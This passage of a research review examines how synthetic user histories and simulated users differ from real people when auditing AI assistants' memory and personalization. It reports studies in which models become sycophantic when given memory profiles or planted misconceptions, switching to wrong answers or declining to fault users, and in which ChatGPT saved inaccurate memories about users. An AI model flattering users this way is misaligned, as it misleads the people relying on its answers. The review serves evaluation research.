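Products now try to update memories that have gone out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a memory about a planned July trip to Singapore, which the system rewrites in the past tense once the trip is over. When a sock puppet plays out six months of conversations in an afternoon, too little time passes for its memories to go out of date this way. If the auditor asks the test question immediately afterward, the background process that updates memories may not have run. Both problems are inferences from OpenAI's description, and nobody outside the company can easily check them.

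Invented histories also make changes in the user easy to notice. The gluten allergy in PersonaMem comes with a date and a reason, and *Compare Before You Pack* requires its change to be explicit. Real users presumably often change jobs or diets without telling the assistant, so the only sign is a request that no longer fits the old memory.

*AlpsBench* starts from real dialogues, but it does not show how much harder this is, because GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversations in which the user's information stayed the same, grew or changed. The best model scored 0.78 on F1, which combines the share of the right memories that a system produces with the share of its memories that are right. Zhang and colleagues did not study updating.

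### Selecting what is relevant

Benchmark questions usually depend on information planted earlier, so a system loses nothing by searching its memory before every reply. To measure how often real messages depend on earlier conversations, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, collected ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages over periods of 36 to 120 days. In a random sample of the users' messages, 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread, or 1.3% under a stricter definition. When a message needed older material, the oldest piece was a median of 2,157 messages back.

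These figures come from one companion app, and people may refer to the past more or less often with a general assistant. Two of the ten users wrote or received 73% of the messages, and three had no messages that needed older material. Language models did much of the labeling, using a procedure that could remove suspected links to the past but not add any, so the true rate may be higher. Even a rate several times higher than 3.4% would be far below the 100% built into many benchmarks.

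The difference affects what a test of memory measures. Let *q* be the share of messages that need older material. Let *g*₁ be the average improvement in a reply when the model receives the relevant context for such a message, and *g*₀ the improvement for a message that doesn't need older material. The overall improvement is

*q g*₁ + (1 − *q*) *g*₀

In the random sample, the share of messages that needed memory (*q*) was 0.034. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gain from the added context was 0.125 for those messages (*g*₁) and 0.107 for the rest (*g*₀). The total gain was about 0.108, and 96% of it came from messages that needed no memory, because the added context also contained useful recent messages. Someone who saw only the total might credit memory with all of it. A benchmark in which every question needs a planted fact has *q* = 1. It can measure *g*₁, which rests on only 40 messages in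 the random sample, but it can't measure how often memory is needed or what memory does to the other messages.

Models also rate too many user attributes as relevant. Zhang and colleagues paired attributes of their WildChat users with 41 new prompts and asked whether each attribute should affect the reply. Each of three annotators marked about 20% of nearly 4,000 pairs as relevant, while five models marked between 40% and 60%. One small model generated an argument that being "a creative individual" was relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.597) more than the annotators did (0.426), and agreement between models and annotators was lowest (0.300). An auditor who uses one model to check another's selections could therefore find that the two agree even when the selected attributes are wrong.

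The researchers had already used Llama to discard user-prompt pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes, so even fewer stored facts would probably matter in unfiltered use.

How they identified users may also affect this step. They treated all WildChat conversations from one hashed IP address (a scrambled internet address) as one person's history, but a family or office can share an address, and one person can use several. This should matter little at the extraction step, because the model processed each conversation separately. But a profile assembled from several conversations may combine two people, and an attribute that seems irrelevant or contradictory may be true of the other person.

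### Using the facts in a reply

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues had five models each write one reply using the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant and one without them. The annotators then compared the two replies for each attribute on a five-point scale. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized reply equal to or worse than the generic one. The average rating was 3.18, where 3 means no preference.

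Language models gave the same replies higher ratings than the annotators did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open models rated replies higher when they mentioned a user's attribute outright ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. A synthetic test judged by a language model could therefore reward a reply for mentioning the planted fact, even if the fact didn't improve the reply.

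The human ratings are also limited because the annotators were not the users and had to guess what somebody else would want. They agreed only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.310). The person interested in machine learning might have liked the reply better, or found it more intrusive. This step and the selection step show that models and people judge personalization differently, but only the extraction step compares real histories with synthetic ones.

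How an auditor labels a memory can also affect how often the model mentions it. Behnam and colleagues gave a model the same ten earlier messages under two different headings. The model brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the heading called the messages memories. An audit that pastes invented facts into the prompt under such a heading may overstate how much a product would use them.

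### What ChatGPT saved about real people

Until 2026, ChatGPT data downloads included users' saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their records under the GDPR and donated them. Sixty-five of the donors had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

Only 84 of these entries, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT apparently started the other 96% itself. A keyword search can miss requests in other words or languages, but a larger study that searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings had nearly the same result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found requests behind 4.64% of 7,051 memories. Both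 searches could still miss indirect requests. Even so, an auditor who plants a fact by telling ChatGPT to remember it is testing a method that produced few real memories.

In Zaman and Hoque's data, at most about 4% of conversations produced memories, although some users may have turned memory off and some conversations may be older than the feature. In PersonaMem, by contrast, nearly every session is written to reveal something about the user.

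Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the contents of the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health. It labeled 52% as containing psychological content, mainly desires and preferences. Human annotators agreed with the model 93% of the time on psychological content but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% and 7% figures are less reliable.

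The paper also reports that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but this figure is the average fraction of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history. A long history contains most common words, so a high overlap is weak evidence of grounding. The overlap with only the message that triggered the memory was 47%. In a more informative check, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

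A memory can also match what a user typed but be wrong about the user. One donor asked ChatGPT to give somebody, most likely a fictional character, a more interesting occupation than travel writer, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation. Another memory records that the user has "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model." A third donor asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but still a guess.

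Zaman and Hoque used Llama-3.3-70B as a classifier and found personal health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of memories. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers instructed the classifier to assume that any symptom or drug concerned the user unless the user said otherwise. This confuses the user's task with facts about the user, an error Zhang and colleagues also found in memory extraction. Of the supposed health disclosures in memories, 62% were details such as age, gender or occupation. The classifier also gave 82% of memories its lowest risk score, which the instructions reserved for text without personal health data, so by that measure at most 18% would contain any.

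Zaman and Hoque also argue that ChatGPT turns passing complaints into lasting traits. In one example, with details altered for privacy, a memory states that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". This would be a serious problem for a person who recovers. They support the claim with examples and do not count how often it happens. Their totals do not suggest that ChatGPT is more likely to store dangerous material. High-risk entries made up 3.63% of memories and 3.62% of conversations, and symptoms fell from 16% of health disclosures in conversations to 4% in memory.

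Both studies cover only the older saved memories. Zaman and Hoque found no memory entries in current ChatGPT exports, so outsiders cannot use exports to repeat the analysis on the system that replaced saved memories.

### Invented personas and real memories

*EngramaBench* (2026) uses a typical set of characters: a professor, a startup founder, a musician, a product lead and a PhD student. Each character is built around an occupation and has 20 conversations that follow a planned story over several months. The memories that Dash and colleagues print are more fragmentary. One user did not know what a Gantt chart was, another is exploring Schopenhauer's idea of the subject, and a third describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate categories, so they may be odder than the average memory.

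Demographic detail does not make an invented person much more like a real one. Behnam and colleagues cite a survey of 124 people in which demographics explained about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people responded. Having a model write the persona from real conversations doesn't fully solve the problem either. Three AI agents that read the full companion histories recovered 86% to 89% of the details in a reference persona, but for every 100 details they recovered, they added 70 to 80 that were not in the reference.

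It is less certain that real users are more diverse than synthetic ones. Xiao and colleagues criticize synthetic dialogues as too similar to one another. But when Zhang and colleagues measured how much extracted attributes varied between users, unfiltered WildChat users scored 0.656, below two of the three synthetic datasets, partly because so many people talked only about code. A set of 5,000 real users selected for diversity scored 0.737, above all three synthetic datasets. Synthetic users may be at least as varied as real ones on average, but their mix of attributes probably doesn't match that of real users.

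The studies give direct evidence that, compared with synthetic histories, real ones contain more messages that need nothing from the past, more very long gaps before old material matters again, and more text that leads a model to false conclusions about the user. There is reasonable evidence that they also contain more implied facts. Real people may be less consistent, too. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark that combines older datasets, describes REALTALK, a collection of 21 days of authentic dialogues, as more emotional than synthetic data and more variable in how consistently speakers keep to a persona. Synthetic histories also appear to lack unannounced changes, real elapsed time, and events that affect several parts of a life at once, but this is inferred from how researchers build them.

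None of these studies gave real and invented histories to the same commercial product and compared the memories it saved. If the differences carry over to such products, the memories saved about a sock puppet should contain more true and useful facts than those saved about a real person, and fewer details picked up from cover letters and fiction. An audit would then probably overstate how well memory serves users and miss some of the harm false memories cause.

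## How stored context changes an assistant's answers

Stored memories, true or false, matter to an audit only if they change what the assistant tells the user. The field evaluation by Wang and colleagues most directly tests whether sock puppets reproduce that change, because the researchers also put their questions to three kinds of puppet.

### Real accounts and three kinds of puppet

Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into new chats with GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and college majors. Two prompts came from MMLU, a multiple-choice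 test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of simple moral judgments.

The puppets had no accounts. Each one was a piece of text placed before the question in an API call. The preprint of the study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), describes where the text came from:

- **Random history:** a real conversation of more than four turns, picked at random from WildChat.
- **Retrieved history:** one of the 100 WildChat conversations closest in meaning to the question, out of about 478,000.
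- **Written profile:** a one-sentence persona, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in the village, followed by five sentences from another collection, such as "I'm retired. I have eight grandchildren."

For each recommendation question, the researchers took 100 answers from each group and measured how varied they were. They counted the different options, calculated how often the five most popular ones appeared, and computed the entropy of the distribution of options, which ranges from 1.61 if every answer lists the same five options to 6.21 if all 500 listed options are different.

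Recommendations were more varied for real accounts (the field test) than for stateless API calls (the offline test) on all nine questions and all three measures. In the company recommendations, Patagonia appeared in 91% of offline answers and 37% of field answers, a gap nearly as large as Tesla's. Both kinds of history puppet produced less variety than real users, while the profile puppets usually produced more.

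The way the researchers built the profiles probably explains this. Every profile puppet has about six personal facts, drawn from collections meant to be diverse and combined at random, so the same profile can describe someone as a working mayor and as retired. A real account may have no saved memories, as was the case for 15 of the 80 people who donated their ChatGPT data to Dash and colleagues. If an account does have memories, they may be irrelevant to dinner or credit cards, and the product may leave them out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of facts in a profile, so this explanation is untested.

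### Equal variety, different answers

Wang and colleagues consider written profiles promising if researchers can achieve "appropriate distribution alignment", which is a demanding condition. All three of their measures ignore which options appear, so real users and puppets can get identical scores for variety without sharing a single recommendation. This would happen if an assistant recommended Tesla to half of its real users and Patagonia to the other half, but Nike to half of the puppets and Costco to the rest.

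Even the right overall mix of recommendations would not be enough. Let *w*(*c*) be the share of users with stored context *c*, and *P*(*z* | *c*) the probability that such a user receives answer *z*. The share of all users who receive *z* is

*P*(*z*) = Σ *w*(*c*) *P*(*z* | *c*)

If half of the users are vegetarians, an assistant might send them to Indian restaurants and everyone else to steakhouses. If it did the reverse for a set of puppets, the overall distribution of answers, *P*(*z*), would be the same, but the puppets would be wrong about every individual. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant treats one group worse needs *P*(*z* | *c*), and the published comparison covers only the pooled answers. Each participant also asked each question only once, so the spread in answers includes both random variation in the model's output and differences between users.

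The study also included a larger experiment without real users, which has the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave 514 MMLU questions to ten random-history puppets and ten profile puppets. The puppets' scores varied more than those of ten stateless runs, and every Gemini puppet scored below every stateless Gemini run. The researchers suggest that this spread gives a sense of the lower bound on variation from real personalization. But the profile puppets had varied more than real users on the recommendation questions, so their spread can't safely serve as a lower bound.

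On 23% of the MMLU questions, at least one GPT-4o mini puppet with a random history gave an answer that none of the ten stateless runs had given. Some of this is probably chance. A wrong answer that a model gives 7% of the time has a one-in-four chance of being missing from one set of ten runs and present in the next. A second set of ten stateless runs would have been the right baseline. The figure was only 13% for profile puppets, which is odd if personal information is what changes the answers, since a random conversation need not contain any.

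### What differs between the app and the API

Let *F* be the rate at which some answer appears in the field, *O* the rate offline, and *M* the rate in the same app and the same accounts with memory switched off. Then

*F* − *O* = (*F* − *M*) + (*M* − *O*)

The first bracket is the effect of memory. The second is the effect of every other difference between a consumer app and an API call, including the company's hidden instructions to the model, sampling settings, web search and the date of the test. For Tesla, *F* − *O* is 35 − 93, or −58 points. Memory accounts for 5 of those 58 points if the app would have named Tesla in 40% of answers with memory off, and for 55 if it would have named Tesla in 90%.

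The study did not measure *M*. The preprint's survey told ChatGPT users to make sure that memory was on, and only at the end offered to show them how to turn it off. Location is another possible cause of differences between users' answers. One prompt asked for five restaurants for dinner that night, and an app that knows roughly where its user is can vary its answer without using memory.

The survey may also have made the accounts more personalized than usual, because it invited ChatGPT users to fill in their custom instructions before the test. Of the 1,606 people who started, 50.2% did not finish. Some were reluctant to create or log into an account and others found the chatbot too slow, so those who finished may have been heavier users than average. Participants were told to start a new chat each time, but four of the 32 chats that the researchers could check contained earlier conversation.

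The study's main practical finding, that a stateless test poorly predicted what account holders saw, holds despite these problems. But because of them, the study can't establish how much of the difference came from stored context. Switching memory off for a random half of the participants would have made that measurable.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on 2026 models, and OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. For *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to build a personal website, then reviewed what ChatGPT had stored about them. The study was observational, so it can't isolate the effect of memory either. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier sessions, a summary of a survey they had filled in, or, in the control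 group, neither. However, they studied how the people changed over five days, not how the content of the answers differed. The personalized chatbots also had extra instructions on tailoring their replies, so the groups differed in more than stored information.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran every condition through the API to avoid differences between the app and the API. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked the study's chatbot whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. On average, participants made 90 queries and built up a history of about 34,000 tokens.

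The researchers then took ten stories from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. In all ten, readers had blamed the person telling the story. ChatGPT rewrote them as general questions that any student might ask, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" Five models answered in at most 75 words. GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

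Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context: the participant's real conversations, a memory profile of up to 20 sentences distilled from those conversations, and synthetic conversations. The synthetic conversations were short exchanges about facts and writing tasks that ChatGPT generated for the UltraChat dataset. The researchers joined enough of them to match the length of each participant's history. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context, and how many percentage points that rate changed with each kind of context.

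| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (n.s.) | +2.1 (n.s.) | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (n.s.) | +2.8 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

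With a memory profile, Gemini's rate therefore rose from 30% to about 75%. The last two columns apply only to participants who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression has separate terms for gender and politics. Weighting those terms by the makeup of the group gives an average rise of about 42 points for Gemini and about 6 points for GPT-5.1. When Jain and colleagues analyzed all the context types in one regression, they found a statistically significant rise of 5.8 points for GPT-5.1. Profiles clearly affected GPT-5.1 less than Gemini or Claude, but they may still have had some effect.

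In the profile condition, the prompt added the person's profile and also told the model to use the person's traits in its answer. The real conversations came with no such instruction. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more than the information. They could have tested this by giving each model another participant's profile with the same instruction.

In a second experiment, participants rated how closely political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Adding a participant's history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved when the model could infer the participant's politics. With each step up a five-step scale of accuracy, the match improved by 0.20 points on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Among participants, 45% said Claude's guess about their politics was at least somewhat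 accurate, and 71% said the same of GPT-4.1 Mini's.

Invented histories tend to be explicit, so a model could infer the politics of nearly every simulated user. The audit would then overestimate how often an assistant tells real people what they already think.

### Placebo histories

Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when given synthetic conversations that belonged to no user. A study that compared only real histories with no history would have found a 25-point rise and attributed all of it to personalization. The 15-point figure is uncertain because Llama produced nonsense with 55% of the 38 synthetic contexts, and the researchers excluded those, leaving 17. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini also became more sycophantic with synthetic conversations, and all 38 contexts were usable for both models.

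Every test of stored context therefore needs a placebo history: text that resembles the user's history in length, format and position but contains no information about that user. If *Y* is the rate of sycophantic answers, then

*Y*(own) − *Y*(none) = [*Y*(own) − *Y*(placebo)] + [*Y*(placebo) − *Y*(none)]

Only the first bracket measures the effect of the information about the user in the history. Averaged over all the participants in Jain and colleagues' study, real conversations raised Gemini's rate by about 10 points and GPT-5.1's by about 2. Synthetic conversations, the placebo, raised Gemini's by 9 and lowered GPT-5.1's by 9. Compared with the placebo, the participants' own conversations added about 1 point for Gemini and 11 for GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 may have responded more to the content even though its overall rate barely changed. Jain and colleagues did not test these differences for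 significance.

It isn't clear why unrelated text affects an assistant's answers. Jain suggested in the MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes have more effect than its content. Tone could also have an effect, because the assistant in UltraChat helpfully fulfills one request after another, and a model may continue in the same manner.

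Two studies with invented users tried other placebos. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models at Meta with 3,298 messages. A model wrote each message to get an assistant to agree with a particular invented persona, and the researchers counted agreement as a failure only when the message called for correction or qualification. Placing that persona's profile directly before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 points, the largest effect they measured. Conversations from a different persona also raised it, while long, generic analytical text lowered it slightly.

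In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) compared the effects of adding an invented persona or a 136-word description of Washington, DC, to a model's prompt. The model debated a topic, and the user agreed or disagreed with it. A second model then judged whether the reply written with the added text or the one written without it was more open to the user's opinion. When the user disagreed, the second model chose the reply with the added text 50.0% of the time for the description of Washington, meaning the description made no difference, and 84.5% of the time for the persona. A sentence or two giving only the persona's age, gender, education, job status and economic position was almost as effective, at 83.5%. Kelley and Riedl ran this check on one model and one task.

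| Study | Placebo | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Unrelated chats, as long as the user's history | −9 to +15 points, depending on the model |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Long analytical text | Small decrease |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Another persona's conversations | Increase |
| Kelley and Riedl | 136 words about Washington, DC | None detected |

These results are compatible because results from a 136-word text are weak evidence about the effect of 34,000 tokens, and analytical prose may affect a model differently from friendly chat. The result with another persona's conversations is the most important for auditors, since it suggests that part of the effect comes from having anyone's personal conversation in the context. An auditor who used only neutral text as a placebo would mistake this part for a response to the particular user.

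A careful test would therefore compare the user's real history with both neutral text and another user's history, all under the same heading and instructions. Auditors can't edit the prompt in a commercial product, but they could give some puppet accounts a history of impersonal chats and others a history written for a different persona.

Scoring also needs a control. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should ignore memories, removed the memories from the prompts of five models and still recorded sycophancy in about 30% of cases. Without this control, all of that sycophancy would have counted as an effect of memory. The judge, another language model, saw the memories in both conditions, so it may have marked some answers as pandering to a belief the answering model had not seen.

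### Invented users and the same Reddit forum

Kelley and Riedl also tested nine models on "Am I the Asshole" posts, which makes their study the closest synthetic counterpart to Jain and colleagues'. They used 250 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster, and added personas that GPT-4o wrote from randomly combined traits such as age, income and agreeableness. The judge rated the answer with a persona as more emotionally validating in 63.8% of pairs and less directive in 68.3%. But it found no shift in blame, as the answer with a persona put more responsibility on the user in 50.3% of pairs, and none of the nine models differed significantly from 50%.

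Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made three of five models much less likely to suggest that the user was at fault. The difference from Kelley and Riedl's result may not be due to the contrast between real and invented people, because the studies also differed in other ways. Jain and colleagues' prompt told the models to use the profile, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction to use the persona. Jain and colleagues' answers ran to about 250 words, which leaves more room for both sympathy and criticism than Kelley and Riedl's 75. The studies also had no models in common and used different measures. Kelley and Riedl's judge had to choose one answer from each pair even when the two assigned blame equally. If a persona changed the blame in 10% of pairs, always in the user's favor, and the judge guessed on the rest, the result would be 45%, which is hard to distinguish from 50%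 with 250 posts per model.

When given a persona, the models became more willing to challenge the user on open-ended questions asking for personal advice. The answer with a persona was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl explain that the models used the persona's traits to reinterpret the problem. This may happen less with real users, because the personas had explicit personality traits and most real memories probably don't include a personality assessment.

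No real user rated these answers, and a model's ratings may be a poor substitute. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalized research assistants, four language models tried to predict whether real users were satisfied with various aspects of the results. None did better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Beliefs planted in memory

The synthetic studies find the largest effects when a stored belief bears directly on the question. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST from 398 multiple-choice questions about science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a specific wrong answer. Two models then simulated a conversation in which the user expressed that misconception. In one conversation, the user insists that a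 knee normally bends no more than 115 degrees, and the later question is about the normal range, which extends to 135 degrees.

The tested model saw either the whole conversation or the notes that a memory system had extracted from it. The memory systems were Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial systems that developers can add to a model. The researchers took the questions that the model answered correctly without context and defined sycophancy as the share of these on which it switched to the planted wrong answer when given context.

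On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes, and GPT-5.2's rose from 6.1% to 41.0%. The increases in science were much smaller, from 6.1% to 10.2% for Claude and from 4.9% to 7.8% for GPT-5.2. The science figures also don't quite fit the definition of sycophancy. Switching to the planted answer is one way of abandoning a correct answer, so sycophancy can't be more common than abandonment, yet one table gives GPT-5.2 a sycophancy rate of 4.5% and an abandonment rate of 2.9% with the whole conversation. The published sycophancy rates probably include some questions that the model got wrong from the start. GPT-5.2's rate was already 4.8% with no context.

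MIST has no condition with neutral memories. Since the moral dilemmas have only two possible answers, anything that confused the model would also look like sycophancy. A variant in which the user accepted a correction largely makes up for this. In that variant, the sycophancy rate for GPT-5.2 with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The memories came from the same system and covered the same topics, so their content must have mattered.

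*Memadapter* (2026) reports that adding accurate, relevant memories to test questions cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and that every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The researchers conclude that the memories caused the errors, rather than extra context alone. That conclusion is convincing for questions with several wrong answers, but much less so for questions with only two options.

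Bensal and colleagues also tested the text of a memory separately from the way the prompt presents it. On the moral dilemmas, the rate was 31.2% with extracted notes under a memory heading and 20.0% with the same notes laid out as a chat. With the full conversation, the rate was 21.4% under the memory heading and 12.6% with a minimal prompt. Extraction and the heading both raised the rate, so a puppet whose history the auditor pastes in as an ordinary chat may show a smaller effect than a product with extracted memories would.

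The researchers attribute the sycophancy to information lost when a system condenses a conversation, but when they replaced the notes with summaries, the degree of compression had no significant relationship with sycophancy. Which information the system leaves out may matter more than how much. Mem0 keeps mainly the user's statements, and making it store the assistant's replies too cut GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate from 41.0% to 20.3%.

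On creative tasks in an earlier version of *Recalling Too Well*, outputs matched the user's stored preferences, even irrelevant ones, 87% to 91% of the time with a memory system, compared with 47% to 55% with the chat history. Memory could therefore make the answers each person gets more alike while making answers differ more between people. Wang and colleagues' measures pool all users, so they would show only the greater difference between people.

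Both the synthetic and the real-user evidence show that a short summary of the user can affect an assistant's answers more than the full conversations behind it. Jain and colleagues found this for three of their five models, and Bensal and colleagues found it for all five of theirs on the moral dilemmas. The main uncertainty is whether commercial products behave the same way, since both groups wrote their own prompts for presenting the memories.

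The effect sizes in MIST and in Jain and colleagues' study are not comparable. In MIST, the user has always expressed a misconception about exactly what is being asked. Jain and colleagues' participants had talked about coursework, budgets and recipes, and few are likely to have mentioned anything like the ten Reddit conflicts. Like other benchmarks built on planted facts, MIST measures the effect of a relevant memory but not how often one comes up. The effect was about 35 points for GPT-5.2 with Mem0 on the moral dilemmas. If a relevant false belief were in memory for 1% of questions in ordinary use, and memories had no effect on the rest, the overall rise would be about a third of a point. The share of questions affected would be far higher for somebody who returns to the same mistaken belief every day, and an average over all users would greatly understate the effect on that person.

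## How simulated users differ from people in conversation

Most of the tests above ask an assistant only one question. A longer audit needs a simulated user that replies to each answer, and auditors increasingly use a language model for this. The way the model replies is the behavior policy, π. It affects what the assistant says next and, if the assistant has memory, what the assistant stores.

### Making a model play a user

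Researchers usually give the model that plays the user a goal, a persona, instructions on how to behave and a rule for stopping. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical task from τ-bench, a common test of customer-service assistants. The customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard exists, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. His persona consists of a name, a zip code and the remark that he is detail-oriented. The model has instructions to reveal information gradually and not to make things up, and it ends the conversation with a special marker once the customer's goal is met. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) points out that this customer can't decline the goal, whereas a real one might give up on the keyboard.

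Other simulators have more elaborate personas. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real request in a public collection of chats and uses a model to infer who might have written it. The persona combines one of 70 occupations with a personality type, a level of technical skill and an area of knowledge. It also includes invented memories so the simulated user can answer a clarifying question without contradicting itself later. Fixed rules require short messages and no more than one question at a time.

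Tests of memory also use prompts to make the model act like a real person. The prompt in *MemAudit* (2026), an audit of assistants' long-term memory, instructs the model to play "a specific real person" and not to begin every message with thanks, although the people it plays are synthetic.

### Replacing the simulator with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 paid participants play the customers in τ-bench. Three groups of them covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout. The researchers found differences of four kinds:

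- Communication style: 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry" in 49% of its messages and people in 15%.
- Information: People tended to give details when the assistant asked for them. One participant typed only a name and zip code, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number.
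- Clarification: GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear.
- Reaction to errors: When the assistant found the wrong flight reservation, one participant just repeated "Wrong reservation." GPT-4o apologized and asked the assistant to add three bags to a booking that it had just learned was for a different trip.

These habits make the assistant's job easier. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

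Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each kind of behavior, they compare the simulator's rate *m* with the human rate *h*:

200 × min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*)

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's polite messages, at 49.0% against 15.3%, score 48. Averaging such scores within the four kinds of behavior gives *D*₁ to *D*₄. A fifth part, *R*, measures how closely a model's ratings of the assistant match the ratings people gave. The last part depends on the calibration error, *C*, which measures how far the assistant's success with the simulator departs from its success with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The index is the plain average:

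(*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + *R* + 100 × (1 − *C*)) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
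| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

The single index doesn't show in what ways a simulator differs from people. Communication style accounts for more than 40% of the gap between DeepSeek and people, and task outcomes for only about 4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, but it reproduced the assistant's success rates as well as one group of people reproduced another's. An auditor who wants to know how often an assistant succeeds might prefer Claude, despite its index of 60.3.

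The measures of behavior are also crude because they rely on word lists and pattern matching. The "reaction to errors" scores count matching phrases anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the assistant made a mistake.

Prompting a simulated user to act more like a person didn't help in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but it also used more dashes and didn't show more emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

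### Calibration error and dialect

The choice of simulator alone can change a result. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

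To find out how simulated results compare with human ones, the researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The tasks came from six levels of difficulty, which the researchers had set by running GPT-4o against a simulated customer five times per task. The levels therefore correspond to simulated success rates of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at level *i*, *s*ᵢ the rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ the share of human conversations at that level, the calibration error is

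Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

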